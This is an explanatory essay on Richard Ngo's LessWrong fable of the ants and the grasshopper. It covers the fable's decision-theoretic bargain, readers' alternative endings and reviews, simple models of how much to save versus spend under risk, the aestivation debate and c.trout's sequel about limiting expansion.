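In fragment 12, Ngo tries to say literally what the fable might mean, with technical notes in brackets. The planet is cold because of a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light. The starving "starhopper" is a probe that is almost out of energy. It sends its message in a variant language named after Laniakea, the supercluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. Its cargo is "CEV-sapiens-12045". CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It means what people would want if they knew more,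 thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish to be, as far as those wants agree. Judging by the number, this seems to be one of many versions.

The starhopper is carrying humanity's idealized values through space, much as Shulman's probes would, but it is still losing. A commenter on Shulman's post had worried that probes might be conscious, and that running out of energy might feel like starving to death. Shulman replied that probes would have little room for computation because they need to carry so much fuel and machinery, but Ngo still describes his starhopper as "starving and frail".

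The sentence breaks off at "to ask for", just before "food", and the narrator says, "No, that's not it." Perhaps the narrator stops because the jargon has ruined the story, but the next line suggests that asking was the mistake. The grasshopper comes "to ask for food" in every earlier full opening, whereas in fragment 13 it "asks to trade".

It offers to cooperate in being eaten. With its help, the ants harvest its energy reserves "fractionally faster" than they otherwise could, and they search its mind for any trick that might improve their next probes. In return, they store the mind until the expansion ends, when it can run again on the computronium, matter arranged to do as much computation as possible, that will fill whole galaxies. Ngo said in the comments that helping can take very few resources if it only means storing a mind until you have finished expanding. Summer is still to come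 in his story, whereas in Aesop's it is over before the story begins.

### Why would the ants pay?

The grasshopper keeps its side of the bargain at once, but the ants keep theirs after an immense stretch of time, when the grasshopper can't force them to. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem. A driver finds a stranger stranded in the desert and offers a lift into town in exchange for money on arrival. Once in town, the stranger would gain nothing by paying. But the driver is good at telling whether people mean what they say, and will leave the stranger to die if the stranger would refuse to pay. To be rescued, the stranger has to be someone who really will pay.

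In fragment 13 the grasshopper is in the driver's position, because it has to decide whether to trust the ants. The trade takes place "under timeless decision-theoretic protocols". In timeless decision theory, also Yudkowsky's, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Ants that follow this theory treat their choice about whether to run the mind at the end of the expansion as also fixing what the grasshopper predicted on the frozen planet. If they were going to cheat, the grasshopper would have foreseen it and refused to help.

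One of three alternative endings by the commenter dr_s attacks this step. As soon as the ants have taken the grasshopper apart, one ant calls it a sucker and orders the others to delete the rest of its mind. A second ant protests that they traded fairly under timeless decision theory. The first replies that the universe has "got time in it", asks whether the grasshopper is going to sue, and adds that taking the reserves by force would have cost 30% more.

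That figure lets us work out when honesty benefits the ants. Suppose harvesting the reserves takes 100 units of resources with the grasshopper's cooperation and 130 without it, and storing and later running its mind takes 1. If the grasshopper can predict the ants perfectly, honest ants use 101 units and cheats use 130. The deal is easy to sustain even without perfect prediction, because keeping it takes the ants so little. If the grasshopper cooperates whenever it expects honesty, honest ants use fewer resources on average as long as its predictions are right more than about 51% of the time.

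But dr_s's cynical ant would say that the grasshopper can't predict anything. It is nearly out of energy, and the ants have spent ages improving themselves. They can read its mind, while it may have no way to read theirs. If it would trust them whatever they planned, they can cheat and spend 100 instead of 101. The difference is small, but creatures that record "each tiny computational shortcut" might cheat for it. Ngo doesn't explain how the grasshopper checks their plans. The word "protocols" may refer to an established method of proof, and the bargain depends on such a method existing.

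In another of dr_s's endings, the grasshopper realizes just before it dies that the ants have promised that the stars will be torn from the sky, the dead will come back to life, and everyone will live happily in a heavenly city. It starts to say what this reminds it of, and the ants boom, "BE NOT AFRAID." The joke is also serious, because the grasshopper, like a religious believer, has to give up everything now for a reward that nobody has come back to confirm.

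In the third and cruellest ending, the grasshopper wakes up in endless pain, because the ants had committed to torturing anyone who failed to join them by a certain date. It had never heard of the deadline. The ants have scanned its mind and know this, but they say it could have erased the knowledge to win their pity. They won't even kill it, for fear of what the world would be like if they stopped honouring their commitments. These ants are perfectly reliable, but the grasshopper also needs to know everything they have committed to, including the threats.

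### Who wakes up in summer?

A reader called Mako didn't realize that the grasshopper would live again, and thought the ants had consumed it faster and less painfully, then merely remembered it. Ngo replied that he had meant "waiting to be born again" to convey the revival, but agreed that the phrase came too long after the mention of the grasshopper's mind. He edited the passage so that the mind is now waiting "to be run again, as it had bargained for". The new wording makes clear that revival is the ants' side of the deal, but it loses the religious echo of "born again", which suited dr_s's joke.

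Another reader asked whether the grasshopper would still be itself. Ngo writes that the ants strip its mind bare and compress it "into its minimal constituents", which could mean two things. One is lossless compression, like a zip file that restores every letter of a document. If the ants use that kind, the mind that wakes will have all the grasshopper's memories, habits and affections. Parfit argued that such psychological continuity is what matters in survival, whether or not we call the result the same person, so by his standard the grasshopper would keep what matters.

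Lossy compression saves more space by discarding detail, and the ants would decide which details to discard. They value computational shortcuts, while the grasshopper of fragment 11 valued laughter and love. If they kept only what was useful to them, they could run the result and claim to have honoured the bargain, and the grasshopper would not be there to object.

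## How did readers respond, and when did they think the saving should stop?

On 12 September 2026, Ngo's fable had 517 points and 45 comments on LessWrong, the highest score of any post from June 2023. The runner-up, an essay on lessons from thousands of hours in charities, had 451. (Some votes count for more than others, so the score is not the number of voters.) LessWrong's page of parables listed the fable at 463 points in April 2025, and by June 2026 it had 496 and ranked fifth among all LessWrong posts from 2023. It gained 54 points in the 17 months to September 2026, long after most posts have stopped attracting votes. Comments rose only from 43 to 45 over the same months, so recent readers have mostly voted without commenting.

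LessWrong's curators, who regularly pick posts to feature, chose this one. The curator who announced the choice compared it to "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about how natural selection produced love. The curator wrote that both put existing philosophical ideas into a narrative that gives them "more emotional oomph".

The fable also did well in LessWrong's 2023 Review, which opened at the end of 2024. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and 408 people voted. Ngo's fable came 20th (number 19 in a list that starts at 0), which put it in the top 50 that LessWrong displays as the best of the year. Two of his other stories, "The Soul Key" and "The King and the Golem", came 91st and 123rd.

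Four people reviewed the story. One argued that there is often a gap between working out what a decision rule implies in a hard case and how it feels to follow the rule or watch someone else follow it. The reviewer thought it was hard to reason well about this gap without feeling it, and that fiction can supply the feeling but usually resorts to clichés. Fragment 2 illustrates the gap, because a reader who accepts the argument about incentives still has to watch the ants explain it to a starving animal. The reader's discomfort doesn't show that the ants are wrong, but the ants' feelings are no better as a guide, since they feel proud in fragment 3.

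Another reviewer said the story had made them think a lot about fairness, and about what humanity could plausibly ask of "far more optimized beings" that might not feel charitable towards it. A third thought the ants should have massacred all the grasshoppers for food, then conceded that this ignored the grasshoppers' feelings and suggested that the two gather food together instead. In the remaining review, Raemon asked for the whispering ant to be moved.

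### Turning people away

Raemon wrote the longest personal response to the story, in the 2023 comments. Raemon had become willing to turn people away because helping them had gone badly enough in the past. Raemon also had to ration things people wanted, such as newcomers' access to LessWrong and places at some meetups. Many of those who missed out would never have taken advantage of anyone, and many wouldn't find another place that suited them as well. But Raemon thought LessWrong was good specifically because of its gatekeeping.

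This is close to the reasoning of the ants in fragment 2, but it gave Raemon no renewed sense of purpose. Raemon describes being bitter and sad, and grieving enough "to make do". Seeing "young naive ants" give freely made Raemon a little jealous, but by then mostly cynical.

Raemon was also confused about when anyone gets to stop saving and "do nice things". As Raemon remembered the conversation, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had once argued for putting it off. If the United States had shared its wealth more equally a hundred years ago and grown slightly more slowly as a result, he said, its growth might have been more like Mexico's, and Americans would be much poorer today. Small differences in growth compound, so an economy that grows by 2% a year is 7.2 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 1% is only 2.7 times as large.

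The arithmetic is sound, but the argument also depends on sharing wealth slowing growth by that much, which economists dispute. Mexico isn't evidence for this, since incomes there are at least as unequal as in the United States.

Raemon found some comfort in the good that growth does along the way, lifting people out of poverty while they make art, have fun and love each other. Another commenter was less sure and cited the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people and richer countries report more satisfaction with their lives, but satisfaction doesn't reliably rise as a country gets richer. Economists still argue about this finding. If it holds, waiting for growth adds less happiness than rising incomes suggest.

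### How much to spend now

One reader suggested, in answer to Raemon's question, that everyone should spend something on living well now, in proportion to the chance that saving will fail. Saving always carries some risk, especially over trillions of years, and if the savings come to nothing then the grasshopper was right. Another reader replied that this doesn't necessarily follow, because if twice as many resources are always twice as good, the best plan is to spend everything or save everything. They added that even if extra resources matter less and less, the prospect of much more efficient computing in the far future could justify spending "essentially the bare minimum" today.

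A simple model shows where each reader is right. Suppose savings survive until the next period with probability *p*, and grow by a factor of *g* if they do. The second reader is right when value is linear, meaning proportional to resources. A unit spent now is then worth 1, and a unit saved is worth *pg* on average. If *p* is 0.9 and *g* is 2, a saved unit is worth 1.8, so it is best to save everything despite the 10% risk of losing it all. If *p* falls to 0.4, a saved unit is worth only 0.8, so it is best to spend everything.

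But linear value leads to an absurd result when there is no deadline. If *pg* is above 1 in every period, saving is always better than spending, so the saver never spends anything and never benefits. Ngo's ants have a deadline, because they will eventually run out of reachable galaxies.

Now suppose that value is logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, whether from one unit to two or from a million to two million. With two periods, someone who spends a share *s* now wants to maximize

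ln(*s*) + *p* × ln(*g* × (1 − *s*)).

The second term equals *p* × ln(*g*) + *p* × ln(1 − *s*). The first part doesn't depend on how much the person spends now, so it doesn't affect the choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/*s* = *p*/(1 − *s*), so *s* = 1/(1 + *p*). With a 90% chance of survival, the best share to spend now is about 53%, and with no risk it is half. Greater efficiency makes each saved unit go further, but it also makes the future saver richer, so each extra unit adds less value, and with logarithmic value these two effects cancel exactly.

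The second reader's claim about efficiency would hold if value levelled off more slowly. Suppose value rises with the square root of resources, so four times the resources are twice as good. The best share to spend is then 1/(1 + *p*²*g*), which shrinks as *g* grows. The table compares the three cases over two periods, with a 90% chance of survival.

| How value rises with resources | Share to spend now if savings grow by 5% | Share to spend now if savings grow a hundredfold |
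|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100% | 0% |
| With the square root | 54% | 1% |
| With the logarithm | 53% | 53% |

A longer future justifies more saving, even when value is logarithmic. With *n* periods, the best share to spend in the first is 1/(1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup>). As *n* increases, this approaches 1 − *p*, the chance of losing everything before the next period, so the first reader's rule is exactly right in the limit. Someone facing a 10% risk each period should spend 10% of what they have, and someone facing a one-in-a-million risk should spend a millionth. Near-total saving therefore makes sense only when the risk is low and the horizon is long, and better computers don't strengthen the case for it.

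Another commenter pointed out that the same relationship between risk and impatience appears in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems with rewards. Designers often make later rewards count for less, which has the same effect as a fixed chance at every step that the system "dies" and earns nothing more.

A small share of a vast stockpile can still be enormous. Raemon worried that it might be wrong to set aside even one solar system for "inefficient biological humans", because trillions of poor but efficient minds might later resent the waste. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who owned all of them could spend one star's worth of resources per period as long as the risk of losing the rest was at least one in 100 billion. Under the linear rule, the minds' resentment would be justified.

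The model treats the spender and the saver as one person, so it can't address an objection from a reader called Ben. He argued that individuals can weigh the risks of deferring their own pleasures, but a society that demands such sacrifices for people not yet born has to use coercion. He recalled a Chinese Communist Party official who admitted that a policy, probably the Great Leap Forward, had killed many people and ruined the lives of most of a generation, but who defended it because it would enrich later generations.

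### Does it pay to wait for the cold?

Raemon vaguely remembered hearing that computers will run more efficiently when the universe is colder. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković made this argument in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017). It relies on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is a physical constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. If the temperature halves, the same energy can erase twice as many bits. Empty space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will become far colder. The three estimated that a civilization could do about 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computing if it saved its energy until then.

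They suggested that we might not see alien civilizations because they are sleeping until the universe cools. They called this aestivation, the zoologists' word for sleeping through summer heat. This reverses the fable, since the sensible creatures rest in summer and start singing in winter.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the argument in a 2019 comment on the paper. They pointed out that a computer can get rid of unwanted information without heating empty space, by transferring the disorder to anything that is still in an orderly state, and today's universe is full of such things. For example, the computer can move an unwanted bit onto a blank memory chip. Each bit uses up one blank space at any temperature, and waiting for the universe to cool doesn't create more blank spaces.

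If they are right, waiting multiplies resources by about 1 rather than 10<sup>30</sup>. This doesn't change the decision for someone with logarithmic value, but it reverses the decision for someone with linear value, because without growth even a tiny risk makes it better to spend now.

There may still be a good reason to collect resources quickly, since stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. One commenter imagined machines that break up stars to stop the waste, let the galaxy go dim, and then live slowly on what they have kept. But collecting resources early doesn't rule out enjoying some of them early too.

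### Competition that never ends

People can follow a sensible rule about spending only if their rivals let them. In his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Scott Alexander used Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, to represent competition that pushes everyone to give up what they value to keep up. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If each installs a filter for $300 a month, they each earn $700. If one farmer then switches off the filter, that farm earns $999, while every other farm's profit drops to $699. The others are tempted to do the same, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

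Raemon wondered whether the people who "concede most to moloch" would end up with the universe. Rereading Alexander's essay had also prompted a more personal fear, "what if I never get to rest?" Raemon worried that human values might always be precarious, and that colonists sent out to protect them might drift away from those values, too far off for anyone to correct. Raemon called the personal part of this fear "fairly silly", because by then it would take few resources to build AIs to do the defending.

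Another commenter imagined a future in which defence takes up nearly all the available time. Over long enough periods even very unlikely accidents become probable, so a cosmic computer might spend most of its existence checking itself for errors and only brief intervals running the minds it was built for. Those minds would experience the intervals as continuous life, without noticing the waits between them.

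Raemon didn't want to live "exponentially" in any case, and preferred a simple village with small projects. In video games about building a civilization, Raemon enjoys the early phases and dislikes managing the vast industries that come later. According to the comment, the kind of humanity Raemon cares about doesn't need billions of years to flourish, only perhaps "a few hundred thousand years" of utopia, after which people might be ready to ask what comes next.

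Raemon's answer differs from both sides' in the dispute over spending because it sets an amount that would be enough, beyond which more matters much less. If Raemon is right, the ants could provide the summer from a tiny part of their winnings and keep expanding with the rest.

### A summer without conquest

The writer c.trout wanted to stop the expansion itself. *A few more ants and grasshoppers*, posted on 17 June 2023, is less polished than Ngo's fable and much less popular, with 16 points in April 2025. It opens with a winter caused by the ants, then imagines a separate case in which a planet has enough resources for the ants to reach the stars before they ruin their home. These ants once robbed and murdered grasshoppers, but now they use loans, cheap goods and "pretty graphs that go up", and hem in anyone who still refuses to join. When they say that the universe rewards only efficient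 colonization, the grasshopper replies that power doesn't make them right and that they are responsible for their colony's appetites.

The ants answer that expansion may be their best chance to defeat Moloch "once and for all". The grasshopper calls this a gamble that depends on whether they survive, how far they can spread, and whether their values last the journey. It also depends on what those values are, because someone who mainly wants to relax at home may do better by staying there. If the ants value good character, they should hesitate before committing to a system they find gluttonous. The grasshopper also doubts that an economy built for growth would stop peacefully when there was nothing left to take.

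In the last part, the grasshopper allies with ants who dislike the system but can't risk leaving it. They limit competition through carefully designed rules and through customs, which c.trout models on weekends and holidays. They keep enough industry to protect themselves against 90% of possible winters. They never defeat Moloch for good, so each generation has to keep guarding against it.

In the comments, c.trout said the story was meant to set up a comparison between conquest and a society that "passes the torch", which might last 100,000 or a million years and which c.trout thought much more likely to succeed. The better choice depends heavily on how value rises with resources, as it did for the individual saver. Suppose, with invented figures, that the modest society is sure to get a million good years, while conquest brings the equivalent of 10<sup>30</sup> good years if it works and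 one last good year if it fails. If value rises linearly, conquest is the better bet when its chance of success is above about one in 10<sup>24</sup>, but if value rises logarithmically, that chance must be at least 20%.

The modest society isn't certain to last either. If a tenth of possible winters would destroy it, it would survive about ten of them on average. To last an average of 100,000 years, it could face a winter no more than once every 10,000 years.

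One reader stopped believing the story when the grasshopper and the unhappy ants managed to organize. This is a serious objection, since Moloch is a name for the difficulty of organizing like this. Weekends show that people can sometimes limit competition, but governments and unions can enforce a day off much more easily than colonists across a galaxy can enforce a ban on racing ahead.

Another reader, who found the sequel less fair to the ants than Ngo's original, accused c.trout of writing like the worst utopians, who give a society features that people today would hate and then assume everyone is happy with them. The reader argued that many people value growth and that there have always been innovators, so a society that never changed would have to repress them. The reader also thought that grasshoppers could cause a disaster of their own if they grew, even slowly. The objection about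 repression is stronger against a society with no growth than against one with restrained growth, and c.trout's story doesn't make entirely clear which it describes.

The same reader thought Ngo's version was "very black-and-white" too. It leaves out a society like dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional civilization of exceptionally good cooperators. Such a society would keep growing without giving up everything else, and it would have come to the ants to offer food rather than beg for it. The criticism fits fragment 11 well, where the only choices are to spend everything on laughter and love or to expand without knowing why. It fits fragment 13 less well, because the ants there at least intend to stop.
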